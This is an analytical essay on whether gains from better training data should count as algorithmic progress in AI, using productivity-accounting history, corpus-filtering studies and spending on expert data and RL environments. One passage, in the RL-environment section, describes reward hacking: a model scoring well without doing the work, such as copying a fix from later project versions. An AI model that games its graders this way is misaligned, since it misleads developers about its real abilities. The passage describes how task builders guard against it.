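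He next lists methods that let a model take in much longer texts at once, which he considers very important but can't put a number on. Another of his categories is engineering that fits a training run to particular hardware, for instance by keeping the chips busier. Such work can save a great deal of money, but the gains are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.

His data category contains expert-written examples, synthetic data and distillation, and perhaps filtering and reordering the training text. The last category is for changes he doesn't think efficiency can describe well, such as training models to reason at length, handle images or use tools.

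Byrnes applies the scheme to nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, while OpenAI spent around $43,000 on GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold reduction in seven years might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the learning method, 2.5× from hardware-specific engineering and 8× from better data. GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from the much more carefully selected FineWeb-Edu.

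The two hardware factors don't affect the FLOP count. Without them, the compute-equivalent gain would be 5 × 8, or 40×, and data would account for more than half of it on a logarithmic scale. But Byrnes didn't check the figures in detail. He has no measurement behind the 8× for data, and the four factors multiply to exactly 600, so the data figure may itself be what was left over after he set the other three.

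Some commenters disputed his category boundaries. One wanted to move reinforcement learning into the learning-method category, arguing that it is an efficiency gain like any other because a small model trained that way can match a larger one trained without it. Byrnes replied that he hadn't meant to suggest that only that category counts.

He draws the boundaries mainly to learn about research progress, rather than to forecast language models. He wants to know whether researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency possible with their data and hardware, or whether thousands of person-years of work could still uncover large improvements in method. Gains from better data are no evidence on that question, so he has to exclude them first. He also expects a later kind of AI that doesn't depend on training data for its abilities. If he is right, developers of such systems would benefit much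 less from the past decade's work on corpora than from its work on learning methods.

### A precedent in productivity accounting

Economists had a similar argument about a residual in the 1960s. To explain economic growth, they add up the growth of labor and capital, weighting each by its share of total income, and subtract the sum from the growth of output. They call the difference total factor productivity. Many economists treat it as technical progress, although it also includes everything they have failed to measure.

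In *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (1967), Jorgenson and Griliches set out to show that most measured productivity growth was mismeasured input. By the usual method, growth in inputs explained 52.4% of the growth in output in the private economy of the United States from 1945 to 1965, and productivity grew 1.60% a year. After they made a series of corrections, inputs explained 96.7% and productivity growth fell to 0.10% a year.

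The last correction is the closest to the question of data. Counting hours worked treats a surgeon's hour the same as a farmhand's. Jorgenson and Griliches instead grouped male workers by schooling and weighted each group's hours by its relative pay. In 1959, men with five or more years of college earned nearly twice the average, and men with four years of schooling or less earned half of it. As the workforce became better educated, labor input measured this way grew faster than the number of hours. This correction alone lowered estimated productivity growth from 0.58% to 0.10% a year.

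Counting training tokens is like counting hours of labor without adjusting for skill. A token from a worked proof and a token from a spam page add the same amount to training compute, and any difference in what the model learns from them ends up in the residual. Following the precedent for labor, researchers would weight tokens by quality and move that difference into a data term.

Jorgenson and Griliches require such adjustments to rest on evidence of quality that doesn't come from the residual itself, such as the wages they used. Without fresh evidence, they write, a change in measured productivity is "simply definitional". For AI, this rules out the easiest approach, attributing to better data any improvement that compute can't explain. Independent evidence could come from market prices for expert-written examples, or from experiments that change only the corpus and so measure what the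 better text contributes.

The economist Edward Denison had raised an objection that also applies to data. New knowledge raises output by making some input more productive, so if economists record every such increase as more input, advances in knowledge don't appear in the accounts. Similarly, a better optimizer makes each token more useful to the model, and an analyst who recorded that as better data would find no algorithmic progress. Jorgenson and Griliches answered that Denison had misread them, and that the procedure he described would make productivity growth zero by definition. AI studies can avoid the problem by separating data quality, which is a property of the text, from data-use efficiency, which is a property of the training recipe.

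Denison returned to the dispute in 1969 in *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis*. He estimated that productivity had added 1.37 percentage points a year to growth, against Jorgenson and Griliches's 0.10. He asked whether the two sides were only classifying the same growth differently, and concluded that they were not. Differences in the years covered explained 0.20 points of the gap, and differences in the definition of output explained almost none of it. The largest single cause was an adjustment Jorgenson and Griliches had made for how intensively businesses used their machines, which Denison rejected.

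The dispute left the treatment of labor mostly intact, since Denison also adjusted labor for quality. The case for moving the quality of an input out of the residual is therefore stronger than the dispute suggests. That does not settle whether economists can shrink the residual almost to nothing.

### What makes something an input

These adjustments follow a principle that Jorgenson and Griliches quote from the economist Moses Abramovitz. Under this principle, an input has a cost, meaning "the employment of scarce resources with alternative uses", and productivity growth is the growth in output that comes without such a cost. For AI training, a practical version of the test is to count something as an input if a developer pays for it and can buy more of it.

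Compute easily qualifies as an input. So do a doctor's written answers, because a company pays for each one and can order another thousand. A change such as the switch from LSTMs to transformers seems not to qualify, because once the idea is public, a developer can use it for free and has no reason to acquire it again.

Once data exists, it fits less well as a separate input. An hour of chip time can be used only once, but a developer can train on the same corpus a hundred times and give away copies without losing the original. In these respects, data resembles an algorithm. A second copy of a corpus, like a second copy of an optimizer, adds nothing, so buying more data has to mean buying text that the model hasn't seen.

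Economists classify things that people buy once and use repeatedly as capital. Jorgenson and Griliches distinguish the stock of machines from the services those machines provide each year, and count the services as the input to production. A corpus could be treated as capital too, but unlike a machine, it does not wear out and can be used to train any number of models in a year, so any rule for dividing its cost among those models would be arbitrary.

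The test can also count the same high-quality corpus as an input for its developers and as part of the productivity residual for everyone else. The developers pay for the labor and compute used to make it. If they then publish it, others can download it free, and under Jorgenson and Griliches's rule a gain that costs nothing in the market belongs to productivity.

Algorithms present the opposite problem, because discovering them isn't free. Companies pay researchers and use large amounts of compute on experiments. Jorgenson and Griliches concluded from their results that knowledge accumulates like other capital and that its benefits come only at a cost. A strict cost test would therefore move much algorithmic work out of the residual along with the data. The test supports giving data its own term, but it doesn't show that data is different in kind from algorithms.

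Limited supply may better distinguish data from algorithms. Most of the corpora compared in *pretraining progress is mostly data* are selections from the same collection of web pages, and the essay describes improvement through better selection as "consumption of a finite stock". Copying a page doesn't use it up, but once developers have found the best pages, they gain less by selecting again. They then have to generate new material with a model or pay someone to write it. The essay suggests estimating the value of data from what AI companies spend on it, relative to compute and researchers. This would measure the cost of new material reasonably well but undervalue a good corpus that is free to download.

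## Filtering classifiers and data mixtures

Filters and mixtures are the disputed items most like algorithms, and they have the strongest case of any data work for being counted as algorithmic progress. Filtering and mixing are mostly automated, developers test new filters and mixtures on small models much as they would test a new optimizer, and anyone can download the published ones.

### Building a filter

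To build a filter, developers label a small sample of pages, train a lightweight scorer on the labels, run it over all their pages, and keep those with the best scores. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes in detail how this was done for FineWeb-Edu. Its developers started from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They first had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, score 460,000 randomly chosen pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. They told it to look for grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favor highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

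Running such a large model over the whole collection would have been very expensive, so they trained a small scorer to imitate it. An existing model turns each page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression uses the list to predict the page's score. They fitted the regression to 410,000 of the scored pages and checked it on the other 50,000. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 AI chips. They kept every page with a rounded score of at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of the collection. A version with a threshold of 2 has 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another corpus made from FineWeb.

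The developers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the score from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. They chose the threshold of 3 because it gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and other tests, such as HellaSwag, which measures common sense. A developer who cared about different tests might have kept different pages.

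In perplexity tests on many kinds of text, the model trained on FineWeb was generally better at predicting ordinary web pages and social media, while the one trained on FineWeb-Edu tended to be better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code. This is some evidence against Byrnes's view that better data barely affects the 3× a year, although FineWeb-Edu came out too late to have contributed to that figure.

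Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, complain that developers usually pick the examples for a filter by judgment and find out whether they picked well only after a compute-intensive training run. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,200 H100 hours. Their alternative takes about 110. They train a nearly finished model on 10 billion more tokens, with 30% of the weight on the text they want to test, and measure how much its scores improve.

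With this test they settled on five kinds of good example: pages that a language model had scored highly, question-and-answer collections, real textbooks, educational text from a language model, and good web pages they had collected themselves. Raw web text supplied the bad examples. They then trained a classifier on 600,000 good and bad examples using fastText, a simple program that judges a page by its words and short phrases. The classifier can score 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors and no AI chips.

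The English part of the resulting corpus, Ultra-FineWeb, has about 1 trillion tokens, or 7% of FineWeb. Wang and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, and report that models trained on Ultra-FineWeb did better than those trained on other corpora made from the same source. One later experiment on old and new corpora uses Ultra-FineWeb to represent 2025.

Wang and colleagues also tried to improve the classifier by retraining it on its own predictions. The first round helped, but later rounds did not, and some made the language model worse. They concluded that the choice of starting examples matters more than repeated retraining.

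### A competition that changes only the data

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) sets up a competition called DCLM to separate the effect of the training text from that of the recipe. Entrants choose one of five scales, from a model with 412 million parameters to one with 6.9 billion. At each scale the organizers fix the architecture, training settings and number of training tokens. Entrants can change only the text, which in the main track they must select from a common pool of 240 trillion tokens. The organizers score the trained model on 53 tasks.

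Li and colleagues built their own corpus, DCLM-Baseline, as a starting point for others. They filtered web pages with a fastText classifier, which they trained without asking anyone to score pages. The good examples were 200,000 items from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training chat assistants, and from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and vote on the answers. The bad examples were 200,000 random web pages. They kept the 10% of documents that the classifier rated highest, which gave a corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens. The classifier beat six other kinds of filter, including one that asked a language model about each page and one that ranked websites by how other sites link to them.

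The examples used to train the classifier mattered more than the program. On an average of 22 tasks, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means a perfect score, a model scored 38.3 when trained on text without the classifier and 41.0 with it. When Li and colleagues kept the program but used Wikipedia articles as the good examples, the score fell to 35.7, lower than without the classifier. The filtering algorithm alone therefore does not explain the gain.

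Some of the DCLM results suggest that a corpus has a quality of its own, which supports giving data a separate term. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting text and found that their ranking at small scales closely matched their ranking at a larger one. The ranking also stayed similar when the standard transformer was replaced with a slightly different one or with Mamba, which works very differently.

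The size of the gain did depend on the recipe, though. Li and colleagues tested the classifier with two choices of training settings:

| Training settings | Classifier | 22-task average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 38.3 | 25.4% |
| Original | Yes | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Improved | No | 39.7 | 25.5% |
| Improved | Yes | 44.1 | 38.3% |

They describe the two improvements as separate gains that add up, but on MMLU the better settings added almost nothing without the classifier and 9 points with it. This is partly because MMLU questions have four answers, so a model gets 25% by guessing, and small improvements below some level of ability don't show. The 22-task average doesn't have this problem, and there the classifier added 2.7 points with the original settings and 4.4 with the improved ones. Splitting the total gain of 5.8 points by the Shapley method gives the classifier about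 3.6 and the settings about 2.2. Someone who added the classifier last would credit it with 4.4.

### A gain of 10× or 3×

Gundlach and colleagues write that the DCLM study, by Li and colleagues, claims a 10× efficiency gain for its baseline corpus. The study's main comparisons show somewhat smaller gains. Its best 7-billion-parameter model scored 64% on MMLU, against 66% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, and used 6.6 times less training compute. Another of its models beat Llama 2 7B by 5 points on MMLU with 7 times less compute.

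Both comparisons are with another company's finished models, so they lose the competition's main advantage, a fixed recipe. The 7× saving also depends on the test. The smaller DCLM model was ahead of Llama 2 on MMLU, about level on the 22-task average (48.9 against 49.2) and behind on the average of all 53 tasks (31.8 against 34.1). So the saving was more than 7× on MMLU and less than that on the 53-task average.

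Gundlach and colleagues note, however, that most historical web corpora in the same study are within about 3× of one another in efficiency between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP. They ran no corpus experiments of their own. Their observation fits the scores that Li and colleagues found for four older corpora using the same recipe, which ranged only from 34.2 to 36.9 on the 22-task average.

The 10× and 3× figures can both be right, because the first measures the gain from the best new corpus and the second measures how much typical older ones differ. A figure closer to 3× is better for explaining progress up to 2023, because developers could not train on DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu before 2024. Estimating what filtering is worth now requires comparing the new corpora with the old ones, and the answer could well be more than 3×. Gundlach and colleagues say that newer corpora such as Ultra-FineWeb might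 have a larger effect.

Li and colleagues' results also allow a comparison of two of the new filters on one recipe. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline beat the same model trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu on all three of their summary measures, so by those measures DCLM-Baseline was more than twice as efficient. But when they scored MMLU with different software, which compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single letters, models trained on the two corpora scored about the same. An efficiency gain can therefore partly reflect how the test is scored.

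The FineWeb paper reports the token saving closest to 10×. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the same model needed about 300 billion tokens of Matrix, the next-best corpus, for a similar score. The paper describes this as almost 10 times fewer tokens, but the ratio is closer to 8. Compute is proportional to tokens when model size is fixed, so the compute saving is also about 8-fold. The result covers only MMLU, and much of MMLU tests the school knowledge that FineWeb-Edu's scorer was built to select.

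### Choosing a mixture

Developers have often set the proportions of a mixture by judgment, or tried several and kept the one with the best test scores. There are also methods that calculate them. One that Li and colleagues mention is DoReMi, which Sang Michael Xie and others published in 2023. It trains a small model and adjusts the proportions at the same time, with this objective:

minimize over θ, maximize over w: w₁ × (L₁(θ) − R₁) + w₂ × (L₂(θ) − R₂) + … + wₖ × (Lₖ(θ) − Rₖ)

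Here θ stands for the small model's parameters, and w₁ to wₖ are the proportions of the k sources, which add up to 1. L₁(θ) is the model's average prediction error on the first source, and R₁ is the error on the same source for a small reference model trained on the default mixture. Subtracting R₁ from L₁(θ) shows how much the model could still improve on that source. Without the subtraction, the method would spend most of the training on text that stays hard to predict however long a model trains on it.

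The maximizing step adjusts the proportions to raise the objective, and training the model lowers it. Suppose the gap between model and reference is 0.1 on web text, 0.5 on code and 0.2 on mathematics. With equal proportions, the weighted sum is about 0.27. The maximizing step shifts weight towards code, which raises the sum. The model then trains on more code, the gap there shrinks, and the weight shifts to whichever domain now has the largest gap. The developers average the proportions over the whole run and use that average to train the large model.

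DoReMi chooses a mixture that keeps the model from lagging far behind on any source, without using benchmark scores. A method that predicts benchmark scores from the proportions, like the regression described earlier, would choose a different mixture if the benchmarks were mostly about code. BiMix, another method that Li and colleagues mention, uses only small models to fit a single formula for both the amount of data and its proportions.

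The value of a mixture also depends on which web text goes into it. Li and colleagues took the proportions Meta had used for its first Llama model, 67% web text and 33% from Wikipedia, books, question-and-answer sites, scientific papers and code, and applied them to four versions of the web text. For C4, an older and roughly cleaned corpus, the mixture raised the 22-task average by 2.2 points over training on the web text alone. It added 1.4 points for the better-cleaned RefinedWeb but subtracted 1.2 points for DCLM-Baseline. They suggest that once a good filter has improved the web text, the extra sources can do more harm than good.

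The gains from filtering and from mixing overlap, which makes the 2026 result for Solar Open 2 hard to interpret. Its developers changed the data selection and the mixture together, and their test doesn't show how much each contributed.

On the single-number view, mixture proportions are as clear a case of algorithmic progress as any in data work. They are a short list of numbers that developers find by experiment, like a learning rate, and they are easy to copy. On the other view, they are a property of the corpus, because a mixture does not specify how a model learns from its training text. The DCLM results partly support both views, since the proportions were easy to reuse but whether they helped depended on the text.

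### The parts of a filter

People who argue about whether a filter is an algorithm often mean different parts of it. FineWeb-Edu consists of code, a trained scorer, the labels behind the scorer, the compute that ran it and the text that was left. The two positions classify these as follows:

| Part | Can others reuse it on new text? | Does it create information or select? | Must developers redo it for each capability? | Single-number view | Separate-input view |
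|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Yes, on any text | Neither | No | Algorithmic progress | Better methods of producing data |
| Trained scorer | Yes, though it may do worse on unfamiliar text | Selects | Usually | Algorithmic progress | Tool for producing data |
| Labels | Yes, to train new scorers | Creates a little | Usually | Algorithmic progress | Data |
| Compute to run the scorer | No, each new collection costs more | Neither | Yes | Compute | Compute, as a cost of the data |
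| Filtered corpus | No | Selects from what exists | Usually | Algorithmic progress | Data |

The code is the part most clearly describable as an algorithm. FastText was not made for filtering, and developers also use it to identify the language of a page. Someone who counts data separately can agree that the code is a technical advance and still put its effect in the data term. Similarly, a better way of sorting ore is progress in mining, but a steel mill that buys the ore just gets a better raw material.

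A scorer reflects the preferences of whoever chose its labels. FineWeb-Edu's scorer gives high scores to pages about education and history and low ones to pages about business, entertainment and travel, so it would be a poor filter for training a model on contract law. DCLM-Baseline has a similar gap. Li and colleagues found that models trained on it did well on language tasks but worse on code and mathematics, and they added two specialized collections before training their largest model. Developers therefore have to repeat at least the labeling for many new capabilities, whereas a better optimizer helps with all of them.

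Only the labels add information about which pages are useful. That information comes from the people who voted on Reddit answers or from the training of the model that did the scoring. Developers need few labels. The 460,000 pages that Llama scored were a tiny fraction of FineWeb. Others can also reuse the labels, as Wang and colleagues did when they built some of their good examples from the published FineWeb-Edu scores.

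The usual formula for training compute leaves out the compute used to run the scorer. For a public corpus, including it would barely change estimates of efficiency. Scoring FineWeb-Edu took 6,000 H100 hours, fewer than the 7,300 that Li and colleagues estimate for training a single 7-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens, and the corpus needs to be scored only once to train many models.

The two views conflict mainly over the corpus itself. Every page in FineWeb-Edu was already in FineWeb, so the filter only removed text. A supporter of the single-number view could reply that a search algorithm doesn't create the item it finds either, and nobody calls the algorithm a raw material for that reason. This is a good reply for the code and the scorer. But a search algorithm works equally well on the next list, whereas a filter depends on a limited stock of good pages.

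How strict a filter can be depends on how much text the developer needs, a limit that a better optimizer doesn't have. Li and colleagues therefore limited the pool at each scale of their competition to about 57 times the number of training tokens. Without that limit, an entrant could have filtered a pool of 16 trillion tokens down to the 8 billion needed to train the smallest model, keeping less than 0.1% of the text. The result might have looked excellent, but nobody could have used the same method to produce a corpus of a trillion tokens.

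Li and colleagues also had to decide when selecting data becomes creating it. Entrants may use models trained on outside data to score pages or even paraphrase them. But they reject entries that use paraphrasing to replace a page with text the model has memorized from elsewhere, because that would bring in outside data. Their rule counts scoring as part of the method and new text as data, although models may produce both the scores and the text.

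The idea of training a filtering classifier on question-and-answer text is public, takes very little to adopt, and works on any large collection, so it's reasonable to call it an algorithmic advance. The gain on a particular collection is harder to credit to algorithms, because it depends on the labels and on how many good pages the collection has.

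## Human-labeled data and data engineering labor

Filtering can only select from existing text, so a developer that needs material that doesn't exist, such as a surgeon's reasoning about an unusual case, has to pay someone to produce it. This purchased data is the best evidence for treating data as an input, and it is the hardest kind to classify as algorithmic progress.

### What developers buy

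The simplest product is a preference label. A contractor reads two answers from a model to the same question and marks the better one. Developers use many of these labels to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, then train the first model to produce answers that get high scores from the second. Each label carries very little information, since it only records a choice between two answers.

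An expert-written question with a worked solution contains much more information than a simple label. Mercor, a company that recruits people to write such questions, had more than 30,000 contractors in February 2026, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026). They included doctors, lawyers and programmers, and earned up to $100 an hour. Their work included Japanese tutoring, financial analysis and teaching xAI's chatbot Grok about internet memes.

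Developers also buy step-by-step recordings of people doing jobs on a computer, so that a model can imitate them. Beren Millidge says these recordings cover most common uses of websites, terminals and file systems. He compares the whole effort to earlier expert systems, for which developers paid specialists to turn their reasoning into code. Specialists now supply examples for the model to learn from.

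### A spreadsheet environment

The most elaborate product is the reinforcement-learning environment, which lets a model practice a job and scores its performance. Barber and Denain described the trade in these environments in the newsletter *Gradient Updates*, with input from 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build them.

Suppose a developer wants its model to be good at spreadsheets. A seller builds an environment, a working copy of a program like Excel, which determines what actions the model can take and what each one does. People then write tasks for it, often hundreds per environment. Each task has an instruction, such as making a table of revenue by region from raw sales records, and a grader, usually a program, that compares the model's table with a correct one.

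The task writers have to check that each task is possible but not too easy. If the model never succeeds, a second person may try the task without seeing the answer. Buyers often want the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. The writers also check whether a model could get a high score without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. In some coding tasks, for example, a model could find the correct fix by looking at later versions of the same project. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to rule out such tricks.

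During training, the model attempts the same task many times, and the training procedure makes the more successful attempts more likely in future. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing. Developers may therefore drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A weaker model could still learn from the dropped task, but a developer whose model keeps improving has to keep buying harder tasks, whereas it does not have to replace its optimizer for this reason.

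Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost about $20,000. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, but one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. A $20,000 spreadsheet program plus 300 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $320,000, within the range of contract sizes one researcher reported.

Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during training. Barber and Denain infer from this that cheap, low-quality tasks could waste a lot of compute. That may be true, but Mechanize would benefit if buyers believed the estimate, because it helps justify paying more for tasks.

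A compute-equivalent gain treats the data as free, so even the lower prices are a problem for the single-number view. Suppose a training run costs $10 million in compute, and spending $6 million on expert tasks would let the developer reach the same capability with $5 million in compute. The compute-equivalent gain is 2, but the total cost rises from $10 million to $11 million. Leaving out the data's cost hardly matters for a filter like FineWeb-Edu's, which was cheap to run, but it matters a lot for material that costs as much as the compute it saves. A supporter could reply that reusing the tasks in later runs spreads out their cost. This is a fair reply for medical questions, but a weaker one for tasks that the next model will find too easy.

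### Spending on data

Companies that sell data have grown since 2025, when Surge AI and Scale AI each took in about $1 billion. By summer 2026, Mercor's annualized revenue had reached $2 billion, double the figure four months earlier, according to a post by its chief executive, Brendan Foody, covered in Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Handshake had passed $1 billion and Micro1 had reached $500 million, Inc. Russia reported, citing TechCrunch.

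These three would together bill customers about $3.5 billion a year, but this doesn't measure what AI developers spend on data. An annual rate projects a recent month or quarter over a whole year, so it is higher than what a fast-growing company has received. Some of Mercor's growth also came from other businesses that train their own models. But sales figures leave out the data work that AI developers do themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently moved substantially more of this work in-house.

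Sellers would benefit from the growth in demand they predict, so their predictions deserve more caution than their sales figures. In a blog post quoted in PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), Foody argues that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models improve. He was announcing a funding round that valued his company at $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that some researchers also think spending on data could one day match spending on compute.

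The buyers' accounts are more reliable but less detailed. In its prospectus for a share sale, Anthropic reported spending $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). The other $5.3 billion had to cover staff, marketing and everything else, presumably including purchased data. Before the prospectus appeared, Epoch AI had estimated these other costs at only $2.9 billion, although its estimate for compute, $6.8 billion, was fairly close. Epoch AI also compiled figures from the published accounts of two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai:

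| Developer | Period | Compute for research and training | Staff | Other costs, excluding compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | About $4.1 billion (estimate) | Included in the next column | $5.3 billion, including staff |
| Minimax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | $86 million |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | $48 million |

None of these breakdowns has a line for data. If Z.ai bought data from outside firms and recorded it under other costs, it spent at most $48 million on that data, about a quarter of what it spent on research compute. For Minimax, the limit is about 60% of research compute spending, but its other costs probably include a lot besides data. Z.ai's staff costs include its own data engineers but don't list them separately.

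Anthropic's compute spending has since grown quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that it came to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. If it did, environments would have cost far less than research compute.

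Anthropic may have spent much less than that. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts its yearly spending with vendors of coding and computer-use environments in the tens of millions, and forecasts that spending will grow 3- to 5-fold into 2026. A venture-capital firm has little reason to underestimate a market it might invest in. But the figure leaves out the environments that Anthropic builds itself, so both numbers could be right.

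For OpenAI, the split has to come from two sources. The company spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for research compute alone in 2026, roughly double the 2025 amount. That would put research compute at around half of the 2025 total, with researchers' pay, data and everything else making up the rest. Ho's essay for Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic are spending "in the billions" on data-related costs, including environments. These accounts are compatible, but they aren't detailed enough to show whether data costs more or less than research staff.

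### What the unpaid text would cost

Developers copied most of their training text from the web without paying for it, so these accounts omit its value. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write such text. They counted the words in the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. These assumptions give a cost of about $2 per thousand words, or $150 for a novel.

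Even at that price, each model's training text would cost at least ten times as much as training the model. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, well above the upper end of 1,000 in Kandpal and Raffel's abstract. They deliberately chose low assumptions. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, whereas producing its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing.

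Kandpal and Raffel use their estimate of what training text would cost to argue that developers should pay the people who write it. The estimate is less useful for measuring how much data contributes to progress. If each input's importance depended on its cost, text would account for none of GPT-4 at the price developers actually paid and more than 99% of it at Kandpal and Raffel's price. Neither share is believable. Developers who had to pay for every word would also buy far fewer words and choose them more carefully. Kandpal and Raffel suggest studying how to divide a fixed budget between text and training.

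The estimate also ignores data quality, which is the main issue in the dispute about algorithmic progress. If a token is three quarters of a word, FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would cost about $24 billion to write, and the 1.3 trillion tokens that the filter kept for FineWeb-Edu would cost about $2 billion. FineWeb-Edu trains a better model per token, but its estimated value is less than a tenth of FineWeb's.

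### Who does the work

"Data labor" can mean several different jobs, and arguments about how to classify it often go wrong because people have different ones in mind.

Contractors write the content, so a developer that moves from medical questions to legal ones has to hire lawyers. The contractors' work is the closest of the three to an ordinary input.

Engineers build the copied programs, the graders and the software that collects and cleans text. Much of this work carries over from one dataset to the next. They also build systems for checking the contractors' work. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it's difficult to be sure contractors aren't using a language model to write their answers. Several people they interviewed said that keeping quality high as the number of tasks rose was harder than finding experts, and was the main obstacle to growth.

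Researchers decide what data to make by finding out what the current model can't do, choosing a range of difficulties and testing whether new tasks improve other skills too. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities. Like a finding about optimizers, this is knowledge about training, and another developer could use it without buying any of the tasks.

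The single-number view is most convincing for researchers, and the separate-input view is most convincing for contractors. Engineers fall in between because they produce both reusable software and particular datasets. The jobs also overlap in practice, since a contractor who has learned where models fail is doing some of the researcher's work. Barber and Denain's interviewees valued knowing where models fail more than a background in machine learning.

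### Counting one engineer twice

Forecasters often treat software progress as the result of research effort. If software progress includes better data, the engineers who make the data are part of that effort. If data is a separate input, their work is part of the cost of producing it. Either choice works as long as the analyst counts the engineers' work and the gains from better data in the same category.

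Suppose a developer employs 100 people, 60 working on training methods and 40 on data. Over a year, better methods give a 2-fold gain and better data a 4-fold gain, which multiply to an 8-fold gain. In the first accounting, 100 people produced the 8-fold gain. In the second, 60 people produced the 2-fold gain, and the other 40, together with the contractors and anything else the company paid for, produced the 4-fold gain.

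An analyst who takes the headcount from the first accounting and the gain from the second will conclude that 100 people produced only a 2-fold gain, which makes research on methods look less productive than it was. The model then counts the 40 data engineers in both the research term and the data term, so it contains 140 workers at a company that employs 100. An analyst can also double-count the gains by multiplying the 8-fold total by a separate data factor of 4, which gives 32.

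This mistake is easy to make, because published headcounts don't separate the jobs. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Using that number to measure research effort would include data engineers and sales staff but leave out contractors at companies like Mercor. Economists who estimate the return on corporate research have a similar problem, because a company's scientists are already in its count of workers.

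Compute can be counted twice in the same way. Foody says Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employee salaries. The price a developer pays Mercor for data therefore includes some compute. An analyst can count that compute with the data or with the developer's own compute, but not both.

### Tasks that needed a training method

The gain from purchased data is also hard to isolate. Reinforcement learning and the tasks it trains on are useless without each other, so there seems to be no clean way to divide the gain between them.

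Millidge points out that reinforcement learning started to work partly because language models had become good enough to succeed at some tasks before training on them. The buyers who want a success rate of at least 2% or 3% also want the model to succeed sometimes beforehand. This starting ability comes from pretraining, so the gain also depends on the text and compute used there.

Economists deal with inputs like these all the time. A bakery with ovens and no bakers makes no bread, and neither does one with bakers and no ovens. Growth accounting, the method behind Jorgenson and Griliches's figures, doesn't try to say how much of the bread comes from the ovens. It divides up only the growth:

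growth in output = (ovens' share × growth in ovens) + (labor's share × growth in labor) + residual

Suppose ovens make up 30% of the bakery's costs and labor 70%. If the number of ovens grows by 50% and hours of labor by 20%, the inputs account for 29% growth, with 15 points from ovens and 14 from labor. If the bakery makes 35% more bread, the remaining 6 points are the residual. The calculation works even though neither input can produce anything alone. When the shares change over time, economists repeat the calculation for each year with that year's shares.

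For a task that costs $1,000, using Mechanize's figure of $2,400 for compute, the data would get a weight of about 29%. At usual task prices, the weight would range from 8% to 45%. These weights are right only if developers adjust their spending until an extra dollar brings the same improvement whether spent on tasks or on compute. Price is also a doubtful guide to a task's value, because sellers charge four to five times as much for exclusive rights as for a task they can sell to several developers, although a model learns the same amount from it either way.

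Mathematics problems with checkable answers existed long before OpenAI used such problems to train o1, its first reasoning model. The part of o1's gain that came from using existing problems in a new way is in the residual, so it counts as algorithmic progress. When developers later bought more and better tasks for the same training method, the additional gain counts as a data gain.

The later tasks can still count as data even though nobody would have written them without the method. Growth accounts similarly record railway tracks as capital, though nobody would have laid them without trains. Growth accounting measures which inputs grew and how much that growth added, but not what caused people to invest in them. Almost the whole gain would disappear without the method, and the same is true of the tasks. These two effects add up to nearly 200% of the gain, so neither can be a share of the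 credit.

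## Synthetic data and distillation

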